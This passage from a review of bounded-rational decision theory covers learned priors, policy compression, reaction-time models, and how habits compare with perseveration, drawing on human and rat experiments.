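Grau-Moya and Braun had no human data to compare with these results and wrote only that their approach "might" provide a model of human decisions.

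### Does a better prior save time?

The number of draws fell in the simulation, but it need not fall elsewhere. The best prior minimises the average *logarithm* of the number of draws, not the average number. The two-situation example shows how much these can differ.

At β = 2, a decision-maker with an even prior needs 1.76 draws on average in either situation and is right 88 per cent of the time in both. With the best prior, the common situation takes 1.1 draws and the rare one 4.4. The decision-maker is now right 98 per cent of the time in the common situation and 47 per cent in the rare one. But averaged over situations, the number of draws is still 1.76, and the success rate is still 88 per cent. Learning has reduced the average information from 0.47 to 0.19 bits and has saved the sampler no work at all. (A prior of 0.72 on A would need the fewest draws, 1.59 on average, so the number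 falls at first and then climbs back.)

In Grau-Moya and Braun's simulation, some actions were fairly good in several environments, and a prior that favours such actions can reduce the number of draws overall. In the example, by contrast, each action is right in one situation and useless in the other.

Before learning, choices take equally long in the two situations. After learning, they are fast in the common situation and slow in the rare one, although β has not changed. A learned prior can therefore make familiar choices quick and unfamiliar ones slow without making choice quicker on average. It also lowers accuracy in the rare situation from 88 to 47 per cent, a drop an experimenter could look for.

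The finding that a higher β slows convergence is less secure. The update in the third step divides the learning rate by β, so decision-makers with a high β take smaller steps, but this division depends on the units of J. Multiplying J by β, which expresses it in nats instead of utility, removes the division without changing the best prior.

Even with the division, the pattern does not always hold. In the two-situation example with α = 0.05, once the prior is close to its best value, the average update halves the remaining error in about 850 decisions at β = 2, 460 at β = 5 and 870 at β = 10. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which has no learning rate, converges faster at higher β, as Krishnamachari also found with a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time.

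A prior can be slow to settle even without a low learning rate. Agmon, Benger and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems*, proved that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm slows down sharply near the values of β at which a new action enters the best prior. In their simulation with four possible descriptions of a signal, the number of rounds rose about tenfold near each of these values. In the two-situation example, where the critical value is ln 4 (about 1.39), each round removes about 34 per cent of the remaining error at β = 2 but only 7 per cent at β = 1.5. Near the critical value, the new action is only just worth having, so each round moves the prior only slightly towards its best value. If people learn in a similar way, they should be slowest to settle on a prior for actions that are barely worth the thought they require, though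 nobody appears to have tested this.

### More than one prior

A single prior for all situations is a crude model of the driver. The old turn is specific to one junction, but a prior averaged over every junction in the city would only reflect how often the driver turns left in general. To have a 95 per cent prior at one junction and a different prior at the next, the driver needs several priors and a way of choosing among them.

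Genewein and colleagues worked out how a decision-maker should divide situations among priors. The decision-maker first assigns the situation to a category, then starts from that category's prior and deliberates further. Both steps require processing information, which the model penalizes at a separate rate for each step. The best prior for a category is again an average of posterior policies, but only over the situations in that category.

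Genewein and colleagues use a clinic as an example. An automatic system sorts patients into three groups, and a specialist for each group can make further measurements on a tight budget. The patients have a heart disease or one of two lung diseases, and each disease comes in two types. When all types are equally common, the best system sorts patients by disease, and the specialists spend the whole budget on telling the two types of heart disease apart. When heart disease is more common, the best system separates its two types at the start and puts all the lung patients in one group. So how often a situation occurs affects both whether it gets its own prior and what that prior contains. Genewein and colleagues had a proof that their calculation always finds the best solution for a single prior, but not for several.

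In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors*, Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2018) used small neural networks as priors and trained them on the decision-maker's past decisions. The decision-maker starts from an action that one of these networks proposes and tries to improve it in a limited number of random steps. The task had six situations, each with a single best action on a continuous scale.

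A decision-maker with three priors generally earned more than one with a single prior, even though it used some of its steps to choose among them. The single prior had to serve all six situations and usually produced an action somewhere between the best ones for each. The advantage of several priors grew with the total number of steps. Since the researchers fixed that number in advance, better priors improved choices but could not make them faster.

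### A running average of past actions

In life, one action usually affects the choices that follow, so several researchers have added a learned prior to reinforcement learning. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, estimated the prior from a store of past experience. Their learner could outperform a leading algorithm of the time that in effect kept a uniform prior. The result concerns engineering, but it shows that a learned prior can help in long tasks.

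Wu and Sims proposed their own algorithm, MI-SARSA, as a model of how people and animals learn. It extends SARSA, a standard model-free method. The prior starts out uniform and becomes a running average of past actions:

$$p_0(a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\lambda)\,p_0(a)+\lambda\cdot[\,1\text{ if }a\text{ was the action taken, otherwise }0\,]$$

The rate λ lies between 0 and 1. After each action, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the price of information multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the prior. The algorithm then learns from the reduced reward, so it comes to slightly undervalue actions that suit only one situation.

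Unlike in Grau-Moya and Braun's model, the prior in MI-SARSA influences choice only through the values the learner has already stored. The learner does not start each choice from the prior and move away from it, so interrupting a choice early would not make the learner act on the prior. Wu and Sims interpret the penalty as the cost of such a move when they predict reaction times, but their algorithm never makes that move.

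Wu and Sims also tested simulated learners in a changing environment. The learners went through 20 versions of a grid with holes or a cliff edge, with 100 episodes on each version before the hazards moved. With a low price of information, performance dropped sharply after each change, but the learners did best by the end of each version. With a high price, the drop was small and the final performance worse. This apparent robustness comes partly from slow learning. At the highest prices, scores sometimes rose across a change because the learners were still learning the old version when the hazards moved. Wu and Sims varied the price of information but did not test the effect of λ, so their results do not show how quickly a prior should adapt.

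### Where the slowness comes from

Slow learning is partly justified, because a learner has to estimate from experience how often each situation occurs, and a few choices are a poor guide. If λ were close to 1, the prior would mostly copy the last action, and the decision-maker would need the extra deliberation D(p̄‖q) nearly every time the situation changed. A small λ averages over many situations and keeps this extra deliberation low, but after a lasting change, the prior stays outdated for longer. The best rate therefore depends on how often such changes occur, which none of these models takes into account.

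The theory also implies some inertia at any given λ, because the prior influences the choices from which it is learned. Suppose the decision-maker with a prior of 0.89 on A now faces a situation where B is right 80 per cent of the time. At β = 2, they still choose B only 38 per cent of the time at first, and the running average includes their mistaken choices. With λ = 0.05, the prior takes about 27 choices on average to reach even odds. If the running average tracked the right actions instead, it would take about 17.

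If the prior on B is exactly zero, as the best prior is for β up to ln 4, it never changes. A decision-maker who never proposes B never takes it, and so never learns to propose it, however often B is now right. Grau-Moya and Braun's parameters avoid this problem because they can make a probability very small but never zero. The driver does eventually learn the way to the new house, so either people's priors keep some probability on actions to which the best prior gives none, or something outside the model leads people to consider abandoned actions again.

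Otherwise, the speed of learning depends on a number that the researcher picks. Grau-Moya and Braun set α to 0.05 without deriving it. The theory is compatible with a running average in which the weight of old actions falls by half in about 14 choices (λ = 0.05), and with one in which this takes about 700 choices (λ = 0.001).

Gershman and Lai estimated such a rate by fitting a similar model to the choices of 85 people, 49 of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder. The participants learned by trial and error which of three actions earned a reward for each of several stimuli. For most of them, the estimated learning rate of the prior was close to zero, so the fitted prior stayed nearly uniform, as it had started. This could mean that priors change very slowly, but a uniform prior would also have been the best one if the rewarded actions were spread evenly over the stimuli. The stimuli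 also changed from block to block, and each appeared only 9 to 15 times.

If the prior changes at a fixed rate per choice, that rate should also be the same in the laboratory as at home, but the figures on automatic behaviour make this doubtful. If a person flosses once a day and the old prior loses half its weight in 60 days, λ is about 0.012. At that rate, 60 trials of a laboratory task would have the same effect, yet Shiffrin and Schneider's letter search took about 900. The comparison is rough because neither kind of study measured action probabilities. Still, a fifteenfold difference suggests that the rate differs between tasks or depends on something besides the number of choices, such as the time between repetitions.

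## Do people fall back on a prior when time is short?

Almost any theory of choice predicts more mistakes when time is short, but a theory with a prior also predicts which mistakes will be more common. Suppose a person chooses among three keys, with a prior probability of 0.6 for A and 0.2 each for B and C. C is the right key and has a utility of 1, while A and B have a utility of 0. Deliberation multiplies the odds on C by exp(β) but doesn't change the odds between A and B, so the person wrongly chooses A three times as often as B at every β.

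The usual alternative is the *softmax* rule, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × utility). This is the same formula with a uniform prior, and it divides the errors evenly.

| β | Wrong key A, with the prior | Wrong key B, with the prior | A and B each, with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 26% | 9% | 11% |
| 1 | 45% | 15% | 21% |
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 33% |

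If time pressure lowers β, both rules predict more errors and more random choices. Only the rule with a prior also predicts a wider gap between A and B, which here grows from about 1 percentage point to 40.

A clean test therefore needs wrong actions that are equally bad but differ in how often the person has taken them before. The experimenter must estimate the prior from choices other than the ones being tested. People must also learn the task before the experimenter shortens the time they have to choose, because less time may change what they learn. None of the five experiments that bear most directly on the prediction meets all three requirements.

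### Puzzles with an unknown time limit

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, fitted the free-energy formula to the choices of 30 people solving puzzles online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles. The participant had to colour three circles in the middle so that every patch matched at least one of them in colour and position, and only one of the eight possible colourings did this. Participants practised four puzzles for 90 ten-second trials, then completed 285 test trials of 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They could change their answer until the trial ended, but they did not know how long it would last, so they could not use a quick method for short trials and a careful one for long trials.

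For each participant, Ortega and Stocker estimated a prior, a β for each duration, and a utility for every colouring of every puzzle. The fitted probabilities differed from the observed ones by 0.035 bits on average, compared with 0.050 bits for softmax. β rose with the logarithm of the duration, so each doubling of the duration added about the same amount.

Because the utilities are free parameters, softmax can reproduce any bias at a single duration by giving a favourite colouring a high utility. But as time shrinks, choices move towards a uniform spread under softmax and towards the prior under the learned-prior rule. The participants' choices fitted the learned-prior rule better.

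However, Ortega and Stocker calculated the prior by averaging the same test choices that they then fitted. This gave the version with a prior extra values estimated from the data, and they don't report penalizing it for these or testing it on new choices. Averaging test choices also can't show that participants had learned the prior beforehand. Compared with the true frequencies, the estimated prior gave slightly too much weight to the most common solution, which fits the theory, since the best prior at a limited β exaggerates regularities. But it also gave too much weight to an answer in a single colour, perhaps only because that answer is easy to enter.

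The test trials included a fifth puzzle, the most common practice puzzle with black and white swapped. Anyone who could work out the answer to the original should have been able to solve this one too, but participants did not learn its solution. Ortega and Stocker think participants had probably learned to recognize the familiar puzzles by their visual features. If so, the time limit restricted recognition more than reasoning. Participants also had to repeat any block of 19 trials in which they failed more than six, so the data may leave out the worst performances, where a default should be easiest to see.

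### Less precision, or less evidence?

Time pressure can make an action less precise without moving it towards a default. In *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (Schach, Gottwald and Braun, 2018), ten people used a robotic handle to reach for one of four overlapping targets, 2.5 degrees apart. They had to start moving within 300 milliseconds, or within a tighter limit, set for each person, of about 200 milliseconds. The movement always lasted 300 milliseconds. In some blocks all four targets were equally likely, and in others the leftmost or rightmost was the most likely.

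With equally likely targets, the tighter time limit reduced the average reaction time from 202 to 154 milliseconds, and the information that the movement's endpoint carried about the target from 1.56 to 1.42 bits. In blocks where some targets were more likely than others, endpoints were less spread out around a frequent target than around a rare one, as the theory predicts for a decision-maker with an adapted prior. When the targets were equally likely, participants came within about 8 per cent of the best performance possible for the information they used. They did somewhat worse when the targets were not equally likely.

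These results provide little evidence on whether errors shift towards a frequent action, because participants rarely reached for the wrong target. When Schach and colleagues sorted the movements by which target they hit, the information came to 1.91 bits under the tight time limit and 1.95 under the loose one, out of a possible 2. Participants knew which target to reach for but varied in how precisely they reached it. Schach and colleagues acknowledge that most models predict greater precision with more planning time. The greater precision at frequent targets could also come from practice. Participants had to repeat 18 per cent of trials because they started too late, which removed the slowest decisions from the data.

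*From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun, 2022) adds a different complication. Sixteen people sorted panels of abstract symbols into two equally common classes within 1, 3 or 5 seconds. Three features, each a fixed arrangement of four symbols, could appear among the distractors. The first appeared in 56 per cent of class 1 panels and 12 per cent of class 2 panels. The second was equally common in both classes, so it did not help tell them apart. The third appeared in 62 per cent of class 1 panels and in every class 2 panel.

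Participants were right 64 per cent of the time when they had 5 seconds, 62 per cent when they had 3 seconds and 52 per cent when they had 1 second. They used both informative features when they had more time, but with 1 second they relied mostly on the first and gave the third almost no weight.

A single prior over actions can't produce this reliance on one feature, because lowering β weakens the influence of both informative features together, as it did in the fitted model. Lindig-León and colleagues then gave each feature its own information channel, with a separate information penalty, before the choice of action. This model reproduced the reliance on one feature and predicted choices better than the single-prior model (p = 0.028). When the time limit fell from 5 seconds to 1 second, the fitted precision parameter fell from 45 to 19 on average for the feature channels, but only from 3.3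 to 2.8 for the action channel. Participants varied widely, but these averages suggest that time pressure mainly reduced how much of the panel people took in.

Using one feature takes less effort than weighing more of the evidence, but it is different from falling back on a default action. Someone who looks for the first feature and answers accordingly still responds to the panel, whereas someone acting on the prior chooses with the same probabilities whatever the panel contains. The experiment could hardly have revealed a default action anyway, because with two equally common classes the prior is close to even and acting on it looks like guessing.

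Participants probably guessed a good deal. Someone who always used the first feature alone would be right 72 per cent of the time, and someone using the best possible strategy would be right 80 per cent of the time. In the fast condition, participants were right 52 per cent of the time, barely above chance, so the one-feature rule describes only the small part of their behaviour that depended on the panel. Even with five seconds, they did worse than someone following that rule without error.

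### Errors on a frequent key

The most direct evidence comes from *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. Lai and Gershman had 200 people learn by trial and error which of three keys earned a reward for each of three pictures. Every participant did three tasks, each with a control condition.

In the first task, one picture appeared 90 times and the other two 30 times each, so its key was correct most often. For each of the rarer pictures, the two wrong keys were equally unlikely to earn a reward, so a difference in how often people chose them would be evidence of a prior. Participants chose the frequent key more often than the other wrong key, but the effects were small (Cohen's *d* was 0.25 for one picture and 0.15 for the other). Cohen's *d* is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people. If the differences follow a bell curve,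 these values mean that about 60 and 56 per cent of people lean towards the frequent key, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

In the second task, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second correct key. Participants preferred the shared key even though the other was rewarded equally (*d* = 0.31 and 0.34). Together, the two tasks give reasonable evidence that people favour an action they take often, even where it has no advantage. Neither task varied the time available.

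In the third task, two pictures shared a correct key and the third had its own, and participants had either 2 seconds or 1 second to respond. With 1 second, policy complexity (*d* = 0.50) and reward (*d* = 0.49) both fell. Participants pressed the frequent key more often for the third picture, where it was wrong (*d* = 0.32, or about 62 per cent of people). Choices also became more random (*d* = 0.39), which the theory also predicts when β falls from a high value. Greater randomness alone should also have increased errors on the second-best key for the other two pictures, but these did not change significantly.

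The theory predicts this pattern, but the third task tests it less cleanly than the first. The frequent key was also the second-best key for the third picture, so people could have pressed it for its value. Participants also learned each block's pictures under that block's time limit, and Lai and Gershman acknowledge that they can't tell whether less time led people to learn a simpler policy or to apply their policy more crudely. Only the second is the fallback that the theory describes, because lowering β for a single choice in the model doesn't change the prior.

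Lai and Gershman also compared five versions of the policy-compression model with three models that have no penalty for complexity. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters. Several compression versions scored so similarly that Lai and Gershman chose among them by comparing simulated learning curves with the real ones.

To check the method, the researchers generated artificial data from their preferred version and fitted all eight models to it. The best three compression models scored within 71.7 points of each other, and the models without compression scored an average of 7,863 points worse. So when compression is present, the method can distinguish compression models from the others, but it can't identify which compression model is right. None of the rival models included a simple tendency to repeat a frequent key regardless of the picture.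 The comparison is therefore better evidence that people have this tendency than that an information cost produces it.

Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, gave people a default to fall back on. Each of six pictures had its own number key. Participants earned 1 point for pressing the right number key and lost 0.18 for pressing a wrong one. A seventh, "safe" key earned them 0.2 whatever the picture, and missing the deadline lost them 1 point. After practising, they did a block of 96 trials at each of three deadlines (0.5, 1 and 2 seconds), knowing the deadline in advance. Liu and Gershman excluded 26 of the 101 participants for missing too many deadlines.

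The remaining 75 participants chose the safe key less often when they had more time. They also used more of the other keys, earned more, and had higher policy complexity. Under softmax with fixed values, extreme time pressure would reduce use of the safe key to one press in seven, so these results count against that rule.

But the safe key is also the sensible choice for anyone who hasn't identified the picture. A number key pays more on average only if it has at least a 32 per cent chance of being right, and a blind guess has 17 per cent. A person with no prior who ran out of time to recall the right key would still press the safe one, because it pays more on average than guessing. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by making a key frequent during training and then removing its advantage before the test.

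Thirteen of the 75 participants did not fall back on the safe key and earned less than they would have by pressing it on every trial. In this group, low policy complexity went with the use of six or seven different keys. Their choices depended little on the picture, as under a low β, but did not settle on the best default. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people had learned the values of the keys poorly. That is plausible, since people who did badly in training also had low policy complexity later, but it means that information cost alone does not explain their behaviour.

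The five experiments give better evidence that people have a prior than that they fall back on it when time is short. Lai and Gershman's first two tasks show a small preference for frequent actions when value is held equal. Their third shows that errors on the frequent action increase when time is short, but it doesn't separate the effect of frequency from the effects of value and learning. The other experiments are consistent with the theory, but each allows another explanation for the change with time.

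### From bits to time

Confirming that people fall back on a prior when time is short would not show how long deliberation takes. The theory measures deliberation in bits, while experimenters measure it in milliseconds. Testing the theory with reaction times therefore requires a rule for converting one into the other, and the two obvious rules give different results.

In 1952, William Hick found that the time people take to respond to one of n signals rises with the logarithm of n. Schach and colleagues give the formula as a + b log(n + 1), where a covers the time for seeing and moving. Ray Hyman extended this result to signals that are not equally likely by replacing the logarithm with the amount of information in the signal.

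Futrell (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production*, shows how a version of Hick's law follows from policy complexity. If the prior is uniform over n actions, and deliberation always ends with certainty on one of them, the relative entropy is log n. If each bit takes a constant amount of time, decision time rises with log n.

With the rejection sampler, by contrast, time rises exponentially with the number of bits if the draws come one after another and each takes the same time. Each extra bit at least doubles the expected number of draws, and exactly doubles it when all the actions are equally likely and one is right. With n such actions, the sampler needs n draws on average, so going from two options to sixteen multiplies the bits by four but the draws by eight.

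Futrell lists both the sampler's search time and Hick's law among the reasons for measuring computation by mutual information. Both support the idea that more information takes more time, but they conflict on how much more. Hick's law is evidence against a sampler that draws samples one by one, but not against one that draws them in parallel.

### Reading a code

Lai and Gershman proposed a mechanism for the linear rule in 2021, and their later experiments use it. They compare choosing an action to reading a Huffman code, a standard way to compress messages by giving common items short codewords and rare items long ones. Suppose a person takes action A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth each. The codewords could be 0, 10, 110 and 111. If the brain reads bits at a constant rate, A takes one unit of time, B two, and C and D three. Average response time then rises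 linearly with policy complexity. Wu and Sims used a similar rule to simulate reaction times with MI-SARSA.

Human data agree with this in direction. In Lai and Gershman's tasks, participants with more complex policies responded more slowly (correlations between 0.51 and 0.67), while the models without compression predicted the opposite. Differences in effort could contribute to this correlation, because someone who tries harder may both take longer and distinguish the pictures better.

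Liu and Gershman found that response time rose by about 0.27 seconds per bit of policy complexity. Adding the number of different keys a participant used explained little more of the variation in response time, and its effect was no longer significant when they counted keys differently. This suggests that the classic effect of the number of options on response time may largely be an effect of policy complexity. But they fitted a straight line and did not compare it with a curve.

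The linear rule has a problem on single trials because the cost of a choice can be negative. Lai and Gershman define this cost as log(p(a|s)/p₀(a)), the amount by which the situation raised the probability of the chosen action. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, at β = 2 and with B right, the cost is 2.2 bits for choosing B and −0.7 bits for choosing A, but a person cannot read a negative number of bits of a code.

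Taken literally, the code also predicts the wrong errors. In the four-action example, if C is the right action and time runs out after one bit, that bit is 1, which rules out A, the most frequent action. A person interrupted this way would stop making habitual errors before any others. Lai and Gershman avoid this by assuming that time pressure lowers capacity and so leads to a shorter code, but they do not describe how someone replaces the code when a deadline changes.

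Bits alone also failed to explain how response times changed with practice. In some conditions, policy complexity rose during learning while responses became faster, the reverse of what a constant time per bit implies. Lai and Gershman therefore added a second term, for uncertainty over actions:

$$\text{typical time}=t_0+b_1\log\frac{p(a|s)}{p_0(a)}+b_2H(s),\qquad H(s)=-\sum_a p(a|s)\log p(a|s)$$

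They fixed t₀, the time for seeing and moving, at 150 milliseconds and fitted b₁ and b₂ separately for each person. H(s) is the entropy of the posterior policy. It is high when several actions remain about equally likely and falls as the person learns which one is right. Futrell similarly distinguishes the computation that produces the posterior policy from the additional work of settling on one action.

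The second term changes what a reaction time measures. If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the two terms average out to

$$-b_1\sum_a p(a|s)\log p_0(a)$$

Response time then depends on how rare the chosen actions are in the person's overall behaviour. How far deliberation moved the policy affects response time only through the actions it leads to, so a fast response is evidence that the action is frequent, but not that the person deliberated little. Experimenters who want to infer deliberation from response time have to estimate the two weights separately.

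### Do deadlines reveal the cost of a bit?

If deliberation takes time, people should deliberate less when time is valuable. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, assume that people maximise reward per second and that response time increases linearly with policy complexity. A shorter wait between trials should then lead people to use simpler policies, because a slow decision takes up a larger share of the time they have to earn rewards.

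Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024, *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*) tested this idea in two experiments and found that people adjust policy complexity to the cost of time. But any increase in decision time with bits would have this effect, so the result does not favour a linear increase over an exponential one.

Liu, Gershman and Bari also estimated a mental cost, separate from the cost of time, and a quadratic cost fitted best. They assumed that time rises linearly with bits. If it actually rises faster, some of that rise could appear in their estimates as mental cost.

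The reaching experiment is a rough check on the linear rule. Schach and colleagues divide the difference in information between the two time limits by the difference in reaction time, and get about 3 bits per second. At that rate, the 1.42 bits in the fast condition would take nearly half a second, yet participants started moving after 154 milliseconds. They must have gained the early bits much faster than the later ones, at least in this task. Schach and colleagues expect such diminishing returns in general, and a linear relationship only in special cases, such as a search that halves the possibilities at each step.

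Ortega and Stocker's results with puzzles fit the same pattern. β grew with the logarithm of time, and the information in a choice levels off as β rises, so each doubling of the time must eventually add fewer bits than the last. But they tested only three durations, and an upper limit on the information in the task would flatten the curve under either rule. The durations also measure the time available rather than the time people used, since someone who recognised a puzzle at once still had to wait for the trial to end.

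The conversion from bits to time may depend on the task. When people give practised responses to a few signals, they may narrow down the options quickly, so that time rises with the number of bits. When they have to search for an answer, they may try one candidate after another, so that time rises with the number of draws. This would reconcile Hick's law with the puzzle results, but it would mean that a bit does not correspond to a fixed amount of time.

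### Data that could separate the accounts

Logarithmic response times alone do not prove that people read a code, because a race between accumulators can also produce them. Boettcher, Drew and Wolfe (2017) describe such a race in memory search, where people look for any of several memorised items. Noisy evidence builds up separately for each item until one total reaches a boundary. With more items, one of them is more likely to reach the boundary by chance, so a person has to set the boundary higher to keep the error rate constant. Response time then rises with the logarithm of the number of items, without any code or prior over actions.

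A better test would vary how often people use each key while keeping the pictures equally frequent, for example by assigning several pictures to one key. In the usual reaction-time task, each signal has its own key, so a frequent response goes with a frequent signal, and people may be fast because they expected the signal. If practised participants are almost always right, the linear rule predicts that each halving of a key's frequency adds a constant amount to response time. A sampler that makes one draw at a time predicts that each halving doubles the time spent deliberating. For keys used on a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of trials, the predicted times are in the ratio 1:2:3:4 under the linear rule and 1:2:4:8 under the sampler.

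The sampler and Lai and Gershman's equation also make different predictions about the speed of errors. In the same situation and at the same β, the sampler takes the same average time to press the frequent key wrongly as to press the rare key correctly. In Lai and Gershman's equation, the uncertainty term is the same for both presses, but the information term is smaller for the frequent key, so the error should be faster. In the example with a prior of 0.9 on A, the information terms differ by 2.9 bits.

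The two mechanisms also differ in how much response times vary. In the same example, the sampler's number of draws has a standard deviation of 4.0 when B is right and 0.3 when A is right. If people sample, their responses should therefore be much more variable, as well as slower, when they go against the prior. A code reader always takes the same number of steps for a given action, so any variation in its response times for that action would have to come from elsewhere.

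To isolate the effect of time pressure, experimenters would need to measure the prior separately from the choices under test. Schach and colleagues suggest inserting trials with almost no time to think, assuming that the prior changes much more slowly than a single decision takes. They warn that people may fail to respond on these trials instead of acting on the prior. Forced-response experiments, which dictate when a person must act, partly avoid this problem and can measure choices at many points in time.

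## Is a learned prior the same thing as a habit?

In the animal-learning sense, a habit is triggered by a particular situation and persists when its outcome loses value. A learned prior can produce most of that persistence with no added assumptions. It is harder to explain why a habit depends on the situation, because the simplest version of the theory has the same prior in every situation.

### A devalued lever

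Suppose a hungry rat can press a lever for food or leave it alone, and pressing is better by 1. The experimenter then pairs the food with illness, so leaving the lever alone becomes better by 1. At β = 2, deliberation now multiplies the rat's prior odds on pressing by exp(−2), or 0.135.

After moderate training, the prior probability of pressing might be 0.7. Deliberation cuts the odds from 2.3 to 0.32, and the rat presses 24 per cent of the time. After long training, the prior might be 0.99. The same deliberation cuts the odds from 99 to 13.4, and the rat still presses 93 per cent of the time. In a devaluation test, the moderately trained rat would count as goal-directed and the overtrained rat as habitual, even though both know that the food is bad, dislike it equally and have the same β.

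Repetition alone is enough to get from 0.7 to 0.99. While pressing is rewarded, the rat presses more often than it would from its prior alone, so a running average of its choices keeps rising. The rise takes about 80 choices at λ = 0.05 and about 400 at λ = 0.01.

How much of this training shows up in the test depends on β:

| β | Pressing after devaluation, prior 0.7 | Pressing after devaluation, prior 0.99 | Difference in percentage points |
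|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 99% | 29 |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 69 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 40% | 38 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 3% | 3 |

The same formula appears in active inference, a theory that treats both perception and action as Bayesian inference. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, describe the formula's prior as "habitual tendencies in the absence of deliberation". But they hold the prior fixed, whereas overtraining looks like habit because the prior grows.

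The match with habit is imperfect even here. Devaluation lowers the log odds of pressing by the same 4 nats in both rats, but the overtrained rat starts so high that its percentage of presses hardly changes. If pressing were a strict habit, a link from stimulus to response with no access to the outcome, the log odds would not drop at all. An experimenter could tell the two apart by making the food even worse. A rat with a prior of 0.99 should press only half the time once leaving the lever alone is better by 2.3, while a rat with a strict habit would press as often as before, however bad the food became.

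People do break some everyday habits when the stakes change. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, point out that more smokers stay abstinent when they get a small daily payment for it. They attribute much of the difficulty of quitting to the immediate pleasure of smoking, which is part of its utility, but they also give habit a role that fits the rejection sampler well. For someone who has often smoked after meals, an empty plate brings smoking to mind, so it is the first option the person evaluates, and often the only one.

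The calculation also assumes the rat has an up-to-date utility for pressing. Stored model-free values could not supply this, so the rat needs something like model-based learning to work out that pressing now leads to bad food. The theory therefore still needs a planner, although the prior could replace a separate habit system.

### Habits belong to cues

The 0.99 figure describes what the rat does in front of the lever, but in the simplest model the prior is an average over every situation in the rat's life. If lever presses made up 5 per cent of all its choices, the prior on pressing would be 0.05 however long the training lasted. At β = 2, even a hungry rat would then press only 28 per cent of the time, and after devaluation it would almost stop.

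Real habits are much more specific to the situation. Drummond and Niv observe that a person who walks home out of habit still turns left at the correct intersection. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment in which researchers gave people stale popcorn. The strength of people's cinema popcorn habit predicted how much they ate in a cinema, but not in a meeting room.

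A prior that ignores the situation is a better model of perseveration than of habit. Gershman and Lai define perseveration as a tendency to act the same way across situations, regardless of reward. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* draws a similar distinction, in which habits depend more on the situation and on reward than perseveration does.

Gershman (2020), in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, tried to explain perseveration, the tendency to repeat past choices. Thorndike had proposed a "law of exercise", by which merely performing an action makes it more likely in future, alongside his better-known law that reward does so. The law of exercise is puzzling because a decision-maker who wants reward has no obvious reason to copy its own past choices. Gershman's answer is policy compression. If a person can use only a few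 bits of policy complexity, the best policy favours actions that are frequent overall, so repetition is a by-product of using limited capacity well.

The theory makes an exact prediction about how strong this bias should be. Gershman fitted choices with

$$p(a|s)\;\propto\;P(a)^{\tau}\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

where P(a) is how often the person has been choosing the action, Q(s,a) is its expected reward, and τ is the strength of perseveration. At τ = 0 past choices have no effect, and the optimal policy has τ = 1. He used data from 91 people who learned which action each picture required, and from 1,000 players of an online task-switching game. The estimate of τ fell between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89 per cent of people in the learning task and 96 per cent of the players. A model with τ fixed at 1 also beat one that let it vary. People with the simplest policies did earn less than the best policy of equal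 complexity would have earned them.

It is impressive that a parameter free to take any value came out near the predicted one. But Gershman calculated P(a) as a moving average over five trials, so this prior reflects only the last few seconds of a game, while a habit takes months to form. When Gershman and Lai later estimated how fast the prior changes, they got values close to zero for most people. Short laboratory tasks evidently do not settle how fast people learn the prior.

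Gershman notes that a look-up table, which lists a response for each situation, needs little computation but many bits. Someone with a hundred habits, each with its own cue, has such a table. Their behaviour therefore has high policy complexity, although the usual reason for having habits is that they take little effort.

### A prior for each context

The obvious repair is to give each context its own prior, so that the rat has one for the box with the lever and another for its home cage. If every situation s falls into exactly one context c, the policy complexity splits into two parts:

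$$I(S;A)=I(C;A)+I(S;A|C)$$

The last term is the cost of deliberation when each context has the prior that suits it best. The other term, I(C;A), is the information that the context gives about the action, and the repair removes it from that cost. A driver who passes two junctions equally often, and always turns left at one and right at the other, has a policy complexity of one bit. With a separate prior for each junction, the cost of deliberation is zero.

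That saving needs a justification, because the driver still has to recognise the junction and retrieve the right prior. Genewein and colleagues' model accounts for this work with a separate penalty on sorting situations into categories, but a researcher still has to choose the size of the penalty. If sorting carried no penalty, the best arrangement would be a separate context for every situation. Each prior would then equal the right policy, nobody would need to deliberate, and the theory would no longer explain why some choices are slow.

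Explaining why the rat keeps pressing the lever after devaluation also requires a definition of context. If "the box with good food" and "the box with bad food" were different contexts, devaluation would put the rat in a new one, where it has no habit of pressing. The explanation works only if the context includes the box and the lever but not the value of the food.

In the simulations of visually guided tasks in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024), the prior depends on what the agent senses, without any information about its goal, while the posterior takes the goal into account. This distinction is principled, but bodily states blur it. Wang and Monterosso observe that habits form in an internal context as well as an external one. A rat senses its hunger, for example, and that hunger also determines what food is worth to it. An experimenter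 who devalues food by letting the rat eat its fill therefore changes both the food's value and what the rat senses.

### Repetition or reward?

Two other accounts build the cue in from the start. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits are value-free: performing an action in a situation strengthens the link between them, whether or not a reward follows. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same learning rule, in which the strength H of the action just taken moves part of the way towards a ceiling A:

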